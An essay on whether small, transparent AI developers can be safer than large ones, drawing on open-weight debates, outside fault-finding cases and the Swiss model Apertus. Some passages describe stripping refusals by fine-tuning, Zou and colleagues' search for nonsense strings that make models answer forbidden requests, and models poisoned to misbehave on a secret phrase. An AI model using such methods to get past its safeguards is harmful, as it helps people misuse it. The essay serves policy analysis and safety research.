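# Can a small, transparent AI developer be safer than a large one?

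## What the claim says

People in the field of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since at least 2015 over whether a small, transparent developer can be safer than a rich, secretive one. An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. A few very rich companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train most of the leading models. Universities, non-profit groups, public research centres and startups also train models, with far less money, computing power and staff, and some of them publish nearly everything about their work.

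In its strongest form, the claim is that a developer with few resources can be safer than a rich one if outsiders can inspect its models and safety rules and have real power to change or stop what it does. The reasoning is that outsiders will find faults the developer missed or would rather hide, and the developer will have to act on what they find. Critics reply that safety work is expensive, that rich companies can pay for it, and that nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

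The claim is that lack of money is a handicap for a small developer, but that inspection and outsiders' power over the developer can outweigh it. Because the claim says only "can", one careful small developer and one reckless rich one would be enough to prove it. The harder question is whether inspection and outside power generally make up for the lack of money. Answering it means comparing developers whose models are about equally capable, since a weak model does little harm whoever makes it.

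François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, come close to this position. They reported on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. They define openness as transparent weights, tools that work together, and public governance, and do not include money in the definition. They conclude that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny and by letting many people in different places fix problems. One remaining gap they list is that the communities AI harms most have too few ways to take part, so the public governance in their definition was still partly an aspiration.

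### Weights, open models and closed models

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that start out random. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text, guessing each next fragment and adjusting the weights slightly to improve its guesses. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model with ordinary software and sufficiently powerful hardware. Producing the weights may cost tens of millions of dollars or far more, but anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

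The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users reach the model only through the developer's service. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude work this way. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4. A fully open model also comes with its code, the training data or the means to rebuild that data, and documentation of how the developer made the model.

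In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues sorted current models along these lines. Their fully transparent group includes Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); the Swiss model Apertus; and Nemotron 3, from the chipmaker Nvidia. A model qualifies if its developer publishes most of the data, which is a fairly generous rule. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires an open-source system to have all the necessary code, data and parameters (weights). Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the data recipe that this definition requires. Most of what people call open AI is therefore open-weight only.

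Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than the original run. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions but refuses some requests, such as one for help with a nerve agent. This refusal is a safeguard, a measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour, and it is stored in the model's weights. Other safeguards are part of the service around the model: filters that check questions and answers, staff who look for suspicious accounts, and the power to close an account.

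A developer that runs a closed model can use all of these safeguards. Once someone downloads a model's weights, the filters and monitoring apply only if that person installs them, and further fine-tuning can remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models more easily, and releases of such models are irreversible.

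### Size, transparency and public control

The phrase "small, transparent developer" covers two separate properties, size and transparency. Public control is a third, and real developers combine the three in almost every way. Nvidia is among the richest companies in the world, yet its Nemotron 3 is one of the more transparent models. Ai2 publishes its data and code, but *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) points out that Ai2 is not under public control and relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power. Public institutions run Apertus, though its scientists keep political bodies out of their decisions.

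Transparency covers both the model and the developer's conduct. A model's weights don't show which dangers the developer tested for, who approved the release, or what result would have prevented it. Safety rules, tests and decision procedures are transparent controls only if the developer publishes them in enough detail for outsiders to check that it follows them. Releasing the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) add in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that without the training data and the later training methods, outside researchers can only observe what the model produces and cannot verify the developer's safety claims.

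Public control is the power of people outside the developer to change or stop what it does. Readers of even a completely candid safety report don't have this power unless a law, owner, funder or governing body gives it to them. The table below classifies developers by size and openness and does not include public control.

| | Weights open to download, in some cases with data and code | Closed: access only through the developer's service |
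|---|---|---|
| **Small** | EleutherAI (Pythia), Ai2 (OLMo), the Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus). Borderline: Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Mistral | Naver (HyperCLOVA X Think) |
| **Large** | Meta (Llama 4), Nvidia (Nemotron 3) | OpenAI (GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude) |

Some of these placements are rough. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is small only compared with the leading AI companies, and it also publishes the weights of another model. Google would need two boxes, because it keeps Gemini closed and releases the weights of Gemma. Openness is a property of a release, and a company can choose differently for the next one. The box for small, closed developers is nearly empty here and gets little attention in the debate, although comparing those developers with small open ones would show how much of any safety advantage comes from transparency and how much from being small.

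The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral are borderline on both size and transparency. They publish their models' weights but not the training data or the full method. They have less money than OpenAI, but their models are not small. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 as having 2.8 trillion weights. That is forty times as many as the first version of Apertus.

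"Small" can refer to staff, money, computing power or users, and a developer can be small by one measure but not by another. About 20 researchers worked substantially on Apertus for six months, and some 80 others contributed less time. Sanders and Schneier put the cost of its computing at between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. No volunteer group could pay that. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). That is roughly ten thousand times the higher estimate for Apertus, though the comparison is only a rough guide because a valuation is not a budget.

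A developer can have little money but enormous reach, which is the number of people and systems a model affects, directly or through copies and modified versions. Mozilla found that in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but Krikorian estimates that open models do about a third of the world's AI work while collecting about four per cent of the money. Reach is best kept separate from size because it determines how many people a fault affects, whereas money limits how much testing a developer can buy and computing power limits how capable a model it can train.

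### Three meanings of "safer"

A safer model produces harmful output less often and resists users' attempts to remove its safeguards through prompting or further training. A safer developer tests for dangerous abilities before release, reports what it finds, guards its computers against thieves, and stops when its own rules require it to. A safer world is one where people are better off, on balance, because the developer exists. This last sense of "safer" includes effects that no test of the model would detect, including the research others do with published weights, the damage strangers do with altered copies, and the influence a company gains when nobody else has anything comparable.

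A model's effects on the world can favor either releasing its weights or keeping it closed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), releasing some models' weights might enable acute misuse even with safeguards in place, while keeping other models closed might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

EleutherAI's model Pythia is transparent but less safe than a commercial chatbot. EleutherAI published the training data and code along with the weights, so anyone can see what went into the model, which is more than most companies allow. But it made Pythia for research and did not train it to refuse requests, so Pythia will continue an abusive text as readily as a recipe. Tan and colleagues argue that open models are often research artefacts and often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded organisations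 cannot reliably sustain testing, training and monitoring. Their argument is about models rather than developers. They favour openness and want public institutions to fund the safety work that open models lack.

### From OpenAI's early emails to the letter of July 2026

OpenAI itself began as a small, open developer. Its founders started it as a non-profit in late 2015 and spoke publicly in favour of sharing AI research. Within days, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued against that plan. The worry was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from feeble to far beyond human ability in weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent the post to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous.

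Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk the same day how he read the post. He argued that if a hard takeoff happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI first. Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the passage during its legal dispute with Musk, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026) later reprinted the whole exchange from court records.

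Sutskever's argument depends on both suppositions, and it concerns published science more than the publisher's size. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex post, has since revised his view of the danger. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explains that he and others had pictured AI as algorithms that could simply leak, before they knew how much computing power training would need. Someone who downloads a model today can use it, but that doesn't make them a leading laboratory.

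The emails also bear on public control. If nobody outside a small developer can enforce its transparency, that transparency lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Four men were on the final message, and no outsider had a say in whether OpenAI's openness would last. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, and by 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. OpenAI became large and mostly closed.

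Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to policymakers, renewed the argument for openness on 24 July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. The signatories wrote that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and build safeguards. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

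Counts of the first signatories differ. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives 35 companies, but the copy of the letter dated 24 July lists 25 names, and Constantin (2026) reported the same number that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face (which hosts open models for download) and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including EleutherAI.

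Given its signatories, the letter is hardly a case for small developers. Its arguments concern open weights and competition. The "control" it promises is a customer's control over its own copy of a model, not the public's control over the company that trained it. Its safety argument relies on reasoning and the record of open-source software, and the letter reports no measurements of AI models.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's website on 27 July, denying that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that more capable open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor their use or apply guardrails to them, and cannot withdraw them. He asked for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable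 model, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Because the requirement would depend on capability, a small developer with a powerful model would have to test it just as Anthropic would.

Amodei rejected two of the letter's assumptions: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it could help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to organise. Krikorian answers that a company's power to cut off access comes from its contract with its customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers. Both men speak for organisations with a stake in the outcome, and neither point refutes the other. Cutting off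 access may stop some attackers even if it misses others. Alexander found Anthropic's statement ambiguous because Anthropic praised harmless open-weight models without settling what should happen once such models have dangerous hacking abilities, which the industry expects within a year.

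## How outside inspection finds and fixes faults

A developer's own staff will always miss some faults. Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, therefore argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety comes from correcting errors, not from secrecy. Konwinski points to medicine, aviation and engineering, which progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes.

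Outside inspection fixes a fault in an AI model only if the developer publishes something, a skilled outsider examines it, finds the fault and reports it, the developer repairs the fault, and users install the repair. In aviation, the later steps happen partly because the law requires crash investigations and regulators can ground an aircraft. People who inspect AI models rarely have that kind of legal backing.

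### What outsiders can check

An outsider can only look for faults in what the developer has published, and each item opens up a different part of the work.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves under any test; what happens inside it; how easily further training removes its refusals | What the model learned from |
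| Training data | Whether a given text, image or test question is in it; illegal, poisoned or lopsided material | Which items shaped a particular answer |
| Code | Programming errors; whether the filters and training method match their description | Whatever the model picked up from the data |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | When a behaviour first appeared | Why it appeared, unless the data and their order are public too |
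| Test results | Which dangers the developer looked for; with the test code, whether the scores hold up | Dangers nobody tested for |
| Records of decisions | Who approved a release, what they knew, and whether they followed their own rules | Whether the model itself is sound |

Most open releases include the model's weights and little else. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, compares such a release to a cake without its recipe. In his examples, a developer who suspects that Reddit posts made a model less safe cannot remove them and retrain it, a regulator cannot search the training data for instructions on bioweapons, and a scientist cannot tell whether the model solved a test or had already seen the answers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the startup Thinking Machines, is more optimistic and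 credits safe open-weight models with making "training choices inspectable". Judging by Marcus's examples, that is true only of choices that leave a recognisable mark on the finished model.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run any test on it, as often as they like, without asking permission. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, notes that outsiders can look for bugs and biases, compare the developer's claims with what the model does, and attack it with the same tools a real adversary would have. The developer of a closed model can shut testers out. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their models' limits. In the same statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation,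 and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she said that anyone can search EleutherAI's training data to learn whether their own writing is in it, or whether a model is repeating text from it.

Checkpoints show how a model changed during training. EleutherAI published 154 of them for each Pythia model, along with the order of the training data. A researcher can find the point at which a model memorised a passage, see which data came just before it, and repeat the last stretch of training with different data. The Open Source Initiative argues that outsiders can help fix bugs in depth if they have the training scripts, data composition and checkpoints, while weights alone mostly limit them to superficial fine-tuning.

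Published test scores are less informative than they seem if the test code is missing. Biderman noted that the same language model sometimes gets different scores on the same test in different papers. Without the code, a reader can't tell whether a better safety score comes from a better model or easier marking.

Only the last item in the table allows outsiders to check the developer's conduct, and developers rarely publish it. The emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open came out because of a lawsuit. By contrast, EleutherAI organised itself as a public chat server, as Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe in *EleutherAI*. Anyone could read and search the group's planning, half-formed guesses and failed experiments, although a few channels for administration and moderation stayed private. Phang, Bradley and colleagues concede that some information should not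 be public, and that the group could not examine every conversation as carefully as a major release.

A developer could also publish its tests and decisions but keep the weights to itself. At a conference in August 2026, Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li made a related comparison, pointing out that nuclear physicists generally publish their science openly while regulators tightly control uranium (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

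### Where the process can break

The first obstacle is that publishing exposes a developer to legal and competitive risks. Biderman said that every month another organisation told her it would like to be more open but feared the unsettled law on copyright and AI training. Phang and colleagues report that outsiders could take EleutherAI's ideas without credit, and that richer laboratories could carry them out faster. Biderman said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that competition and copyright are also why large companies stay silent about their training data.

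Once a model is open, someone still has to inspect it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's working memory can hold. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They count this as a barrier to attackers, but it is equally a barrier to unpaid inspectors. Volunteers may also not finish the work. EleutherAI's members sometimes lost interest in a project, delivered work late or never delivered it. Konwinski's proposal for a research commons with the resources to work at the frontier would hardly be necessary if openness alone attracted inspectors.

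Even a skilled, well-equipped inspector can miss a fault. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, borrow an argument from software testing to explain why. Each branch in a program multiplies the number of routes through it, so a program with thirty successive yes-or-no branches has more than a billion routes, too many to test. Testers try a sample and predict how the program will behave on the rest. Language models accept almost any text, so testers can cover an even smaller share of the possible inputs. If 10,000 randomly chosen questions produce no dangerous answer, then by the usual statistical rule the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion. That estimate assumes that future users will ask the same sorts of questions as the testers, which attackers won't. It also fails for a model that someone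 has poisoned to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. These limits apply to a company's own testers as much as to outsiders.

Reporting a fault is easy if the developer has an address for reports and doesn't punish the people who send them. Deciding when to disclose the fault is harder. The developer of a closed model can repair it quietly before attackers hear of it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to announce the repair so that users know to install it. Attackers may then learn from the announcement what to try on copies that haven't been updated.

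Repairing a model usually means training it again. The developer collects examples of the bad behaviour, trains the model to respond differently and tests it again. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that even several rounds of this give no dependable guarantee, because the new behaviour may not extend to requests nobody anticipated. Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights is even harder. Further training can bring the knowledge back, and removing it may damage useful abilities that depend on it.

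Open and closed models differ most in how fixes are installed. A company that hosts a model can change it for every user at once. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where users choose to adopt it. Many of them run altered versions and would have to repeat their own fine-tuning on the repaired model. That fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safeguards, even when the training examples are harmless.

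People are more likely to install a repair when the fault hurts them. A hospital whose model confuses the names of two drugs wants the new version, but someone who uses a model to write malicious software has reason to keep an old copy that doesn't refuse. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. That is fair for determined users, but too strong for the many people who never try to remove safeguards and who benefit when a fault is fixed.

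### Faults that outsiders found

LAION, a small German non-profit, is one of the clearest cases. In March 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images, which other developers used to train image generators. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the list for images of child sexual abuse and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He took entries that LAION's own software had marked as probably unsafe, compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and had a Canadian child-protection organisation verify matches. He found more than 3,000 suspected entries, and outside specialists confirmed about 1,000 of them.

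LAION withdrew the list in December 2023, as the report came out, and published a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links in August 2024. Outside inspection had led a small developer to act on a grave fault, but the list had been public for 21 months before LAION withdrew it, and people had downloaded it and trained models on it. Runway, which had helped make the image generator Stable Diffusion, took down its copy of version 1.5 in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed in circulation. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the same search on the images used to train its generator DALL-E, so the record of known faults may make open developers look worse than they are.

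A second case, described in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), began with model weights. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and the weights include a list of numbers for each token. Two independent researchers, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, were sorting these lists in GPT-2, an older open-weight model from OpenAI, and in EleutherAI's GPT-J. They noticed some odd tokens near the centre of the collection, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. OpenAI's closed model GPT-3 used the same set of tokens, so they prompted it to repeat the odd ones. Its replies were evasions, insults or different words.

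The tokens probably came from one collection of text and the model had learned from another, in which those names hardly appeared, so the numbers for those tokens had barely changed from their random starting values. ChatGPT was handling the name normally by the middle of that month. The fault was more odd than dangerous, but two people without access to GPT-3's weights had found it by studying a model that a volunteer group had given away, and OpenAI could repair its service for everyone.

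Attackers can also use the same method. Zou and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that searches for strings of apparent nonsense that make a model answer a forbidden request when added to it. The search needs the weights of at least one model, but Spelda and Stritecky note that the strings also work on a range of other models. Zou's team told the companies before publishing. A company can block the strings it knows about, but anyone with an open-weight model can run the program again to produce more.

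These cases show that outside inspection can work, including for a small developer. We can't tell from them how often it works, because nobody can count the faults that outsiders looked for and missed.

### Reading code and reading weights

Supporters of open models often appeal to the history of open-source software, whose code is published for anyone to read. Phang and colleagues compare their research to the development of the Linux operating system and repeat the well-known open-source saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at a problem, one of them will find it easy.

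Flaws in open-source software can go unnoticed for years, even though anyone can read the code. In April 2014 engineers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently reported Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free program that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The program failed to check the length of a message, so an attacker could read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for two years, but OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and few of the companies that relied on it paid anyone to inspect it. Once the engineers had found the flaw, a short check on the message length fixed it, and any programmer could confirm that the fix worked.

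Inspectors cannot look for a faulty line in a model's weights as they can in code. A programmer can follow code step by step because another person wrote it to do something, whereas a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay objects that the code around a language model is the easy part to verify, and that the weights cannot be verified however many people examine them. If that were right, more inspectors would add little, and publishing weights would help attackers more than inspectors.

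This objection is separate from the worry about misuse. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, urged regulators in 2024 to close off large models, according to The Logic's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, and wanted a "huge effort" to protect the technology from bad actors. At the conference in August 2026, Buntz reports, Hinton described University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses language models to look for new security flaws as it spreads. Ordinary worms exploit the same flaw repeatedly, but language models let attackers, as well as defenders, automate the search for new ones.

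Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, offers a reply to the objection about weights. Some of this research needs the weights and the internal activity they produce, and an ordinary closed service provides neither. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes a tool called vLLM-Hook. A user gives it examples of a model's mistakes, and it identifies which internal connections seem to cause them and can apply a correction. IBM's example is an imaginary bank whose assistant recommends a rival's product one time in a hundred. Because the example is imaginary and IBM also publishes open-weight models, the article explains what the tool is for more than it shows how well it works.

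The strange tokens are better evidence, because two researchers spotted that fault by looking at the weights. They had not set out to find it, and they still had to prompt the models to learn what it did. Weights are harder to inspect than code but far from unreadable. For now, interpretability tools seem most useful when somebody has already noticed a mistake and wants to trace it. With Heartbleed, by contrast, nobody had noticed anything wrong until engineers went looking.

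### EleutherAI's case for release

*Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which EleutherAI published in 2021, is the best-known early argument for releasing a model so that others can study it. GPT-3 was then the most famous language model, and EleutherAI, then a group of volunteers, was building a similar model to give away. EleutherAI described the decision to release it as a trade-off and gave three reasons for doing so.

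The group's first reason was that important safety research needs direct access to large models, since some abilities appear only at scale. It argued that GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, so models of that size were safe enough to study, and that people should study them before truly dangerous ones arrived. Biderman said in 2023 that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's models, and the discovery of the strange tokens depended partly on one of those models. But Biderman also told Fortune in 2025 that public research on filtering dangerous material out of training data was rare because most universities and non-profits lacked the time and money for it.

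The assurance about danger has held up less well. EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system might do. Kimi K3 has less than a three-hundredth as many, yet its developer says, according to CBS News, that it beats some leading closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The number of parameters has proved a poor guide to what a model can do, and GPT-3's harmlessness is weak evidence about the models that developers release now.

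EleutherAI's second reason was that OpenAI had done nearly all the damage from GPT-3 (more than 99 per cent, at a guess) when it published its paper, which showed that a fairly simple design worked if one spent enough on it. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. Several companies and institutes were already building similar models, and if volunteers with donated computers could do it, almost anyone could. EleutherAI reasoned that the most dangerous actors, whom it guessed to be one per cent of the total, would cause nearly all the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them.

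The forecast that others would catch up was good. Astral Codex Ten puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, a gap that has held steady for years. IBM cites a count by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that found 84 of the 150 highest-performing models were open-weight, though only one of those was in the top ten. But well-funded companies did most of the catching up. Biderman says that by 2023 no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

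Most people who want to misuse a model can't train one, so they have to use somebody else's. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could see this and ban the accounts because Claude is a closed model. A release therefore matters a good deal to people who could never have built the model, whatever the best-funded actors do. The argument that a release adds little because others will soon release the same thing is also somewhat circular, since each developer can say this about the next.

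The third reason was that secrecy is no defence. EleutherAI believed that companies spent almost nothing to keep models behind a paid service and could then claim to have contributed to safety, while propaganda and manipulation continued by cheaper means. Two years later, Biderman added that the filters on commercial models did more to make them look safe than to make them safe. The nonsense strings of 2023 support that view, but Spelda and Stritecky cite evidence from 2025 that separate programs that screen questions and answers can make a model harder to trick. Even if such screening sometimes fails, it can still stop many people as long as the model stays closed.

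### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how the steps combine. Suppose a model has one serious fault, and each outside reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each reviewer, and the chance that somebody finds it is the remainder:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

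Here p is one reviewer's chance of finding the fault and n is the number of reviewers. Multiplying the result by the share of copies that users update gives the share of copies repaired, averaged over many such faults. Suppose users update 40 per cent of the copies of an open-weight model. A closed developer has only 30 reviewers, but they know the system well and each has a 5 per cent chance. It can repair every copy because it runs them all.

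| Invented case | Chance that someone finds the fault | Copies updated | Average share of copies repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 10 reviewers at 2% | 18% | 40% | 7% |
| Open, 200 reviewers at 2% | 98% | 40% | 39% |
| Closed, 30 reviewers at 5% | 79% | 100% | 79% |

With 200 reviewers, the open developer is much more likely than the closed developer to find the fault, but it still leaves more copies unrepaired. More reviewers would hardly help, because even if the fault were certain to be found, only 40 per cent of copies would be repaired. To match the closed developer, the open developer would need users to update about 80 per cent of copies. That may be realistic if most people use the model through a few hosting companies that install repairs promptly, but it is much less realistic if thousands of people keep their own copies.

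The assumption that reviewers work independently is optimistic, because people who read the same papers and run the same tests tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that no outside reviewer would notice half of all faults, and that each reviewer has a 4 per cent chance of finding each of the rest, so that the average chance is still 2 per cent. Ten reviewers then find a given fault 17 per cent of the time, almost as often as before. Two hundred find it only 50 per cent of the time, and the average share of copies repaired falls from 39 to 20 per cent. Shared blind spots reduce the success of large groups most, because their advantage depends on each extra reviewer adding another chance of finding the fault.

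A company's staff may share even more blind spots, since they have the same employer, tools and view of which dangers matter. If the 30 closed reviewers all missed the same 60 per cent of faults and the 200 outsiders had no common blind spot, the two developers would be level at 39 per cent. A few outsiders with unusual methods could therefore be more useful than another hundred who repeat the standard tests.

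All these figures hold only if the developer repairs everything the reviewers report. If it acted on only half of the reports, each result in the last column would fall by half, and the average share of copies repaired could never exceed 20 per cent for the open model or 50 per cent for the closed one, however many reviewers joined in.

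## Who can direct or stop a developer

Publishing a rule helps because people can't enforce a rule they haven't seen. But outsiders who find a fault also need a way to make the developer act on it, and publication doesn't give them one.

### Forms of control

| Form | Who holds the power | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Governments, and voters through them | The funder sets conditions or stops paying | A developer with other income can refuse the money |
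| Ownership | Shareholders, or the state | Owners appoint and dismiss the managers | Owners may care more about profit or prestige than safety |
| Board | Directors | Directors can refuse a release or dismiss the chief executive | Staff and investors may not go along |
| Law | Legislators, regulators, courts | Compulsory tests, fines, bans, damages | Slow, and weak across borders |
| Contract | Customers, suppliers, partners | Either side can sue or withdraw if the other breaks the terms | Protects only those who signed |
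| Licence | The developer, over users | Sets what people may do with their copies | Hard to enforce against strangers |
| Community governance | Contributors | Contributors discuss or vote on what goes into the model | Contributors choose themselves, and rarely own the computers |
| Modifying or leaving | Each user | The user retrains a copy or switches to another model | Changes nothing for anyone else |

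A licence mostly lets the developer control users, but a permissive licence also limits what the developer can do later. Many open models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so a developer that regrets a release can't withdraw the permission it gave.

Formal power over a developer can fail in practice. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Altman was back in the job within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

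Outsiders often can't tell who inside a company could stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine companies by a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' consent. It also urges OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

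Community governance has produced at least one large model. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, more than 1,000 researchers helped build BLOOM, a fully open 46-language model that the BigScience consortium released in July 2022. People who join such a project can influence it, but they are mostly specialists with time to spare, and the general public is not represented.

Users can protect themselves from a developer's decisions without persuading anyone. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an in-house service, built on Apertus, that the Swiss canton of Ticino uses to translate sensitive government documents. If the developers of Apertus made changes the canton disliked, Ticino could keep running the version it has.

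### Who pays for Apertus and who runs it

Apertus is a good test of public control because public bodies pay for it and employ most of the people who make it. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026, each in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

The supercomputing centre contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities and research institutes, also funds the work, and the telecommunications company Swisscom is the main outside partner. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts the universities' contribution to the wider programme at 20 million Swiss francs, on top of computing time, industry partnerships and donations. The Swiss National AI Institute runs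 that programme. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* records that the executive boards of the two universities approved the institute's creation. A research scientist at ETH Zurich and two EPFL professors lead the work on the model.

Swiss voters therefore influence the scientists indirectly, through several institutions. Voters elect the parliament, which approves the universities' budget. The government appoints the ETH Board, which supervises the universities, and the universities employ the scientists. Citizens can also force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, but this would be a cumbersome way to change how a chatbot behaves.

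The most practical way to control Apertus is through its computing time. The project uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, acknowledged in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people dispute how those resources are shared out. Whoever allocates them could slow or end the project. This is a form of public power over the next version, but it is better suited to stopping the work than to directing it.

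The project's openness is much less in doubt. With *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, test suites and scripts for rebuilding the training data. They used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even when an older crawl had already collected the pages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds "open values" to its criteria for full openness, meaning that anyone can read the principles the team trained the model to follow.

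### How the team chose the model's values

Those principles form the Swiss AI Charter, which has eleven articles and is a little over two pages long. Its topics include accuracy, courtesy, preventing harm, privacy and keeping humans in control. The development team wrote the charter, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Article 10 forbids the model from developing or expressing interests of its own, including self-preservation.

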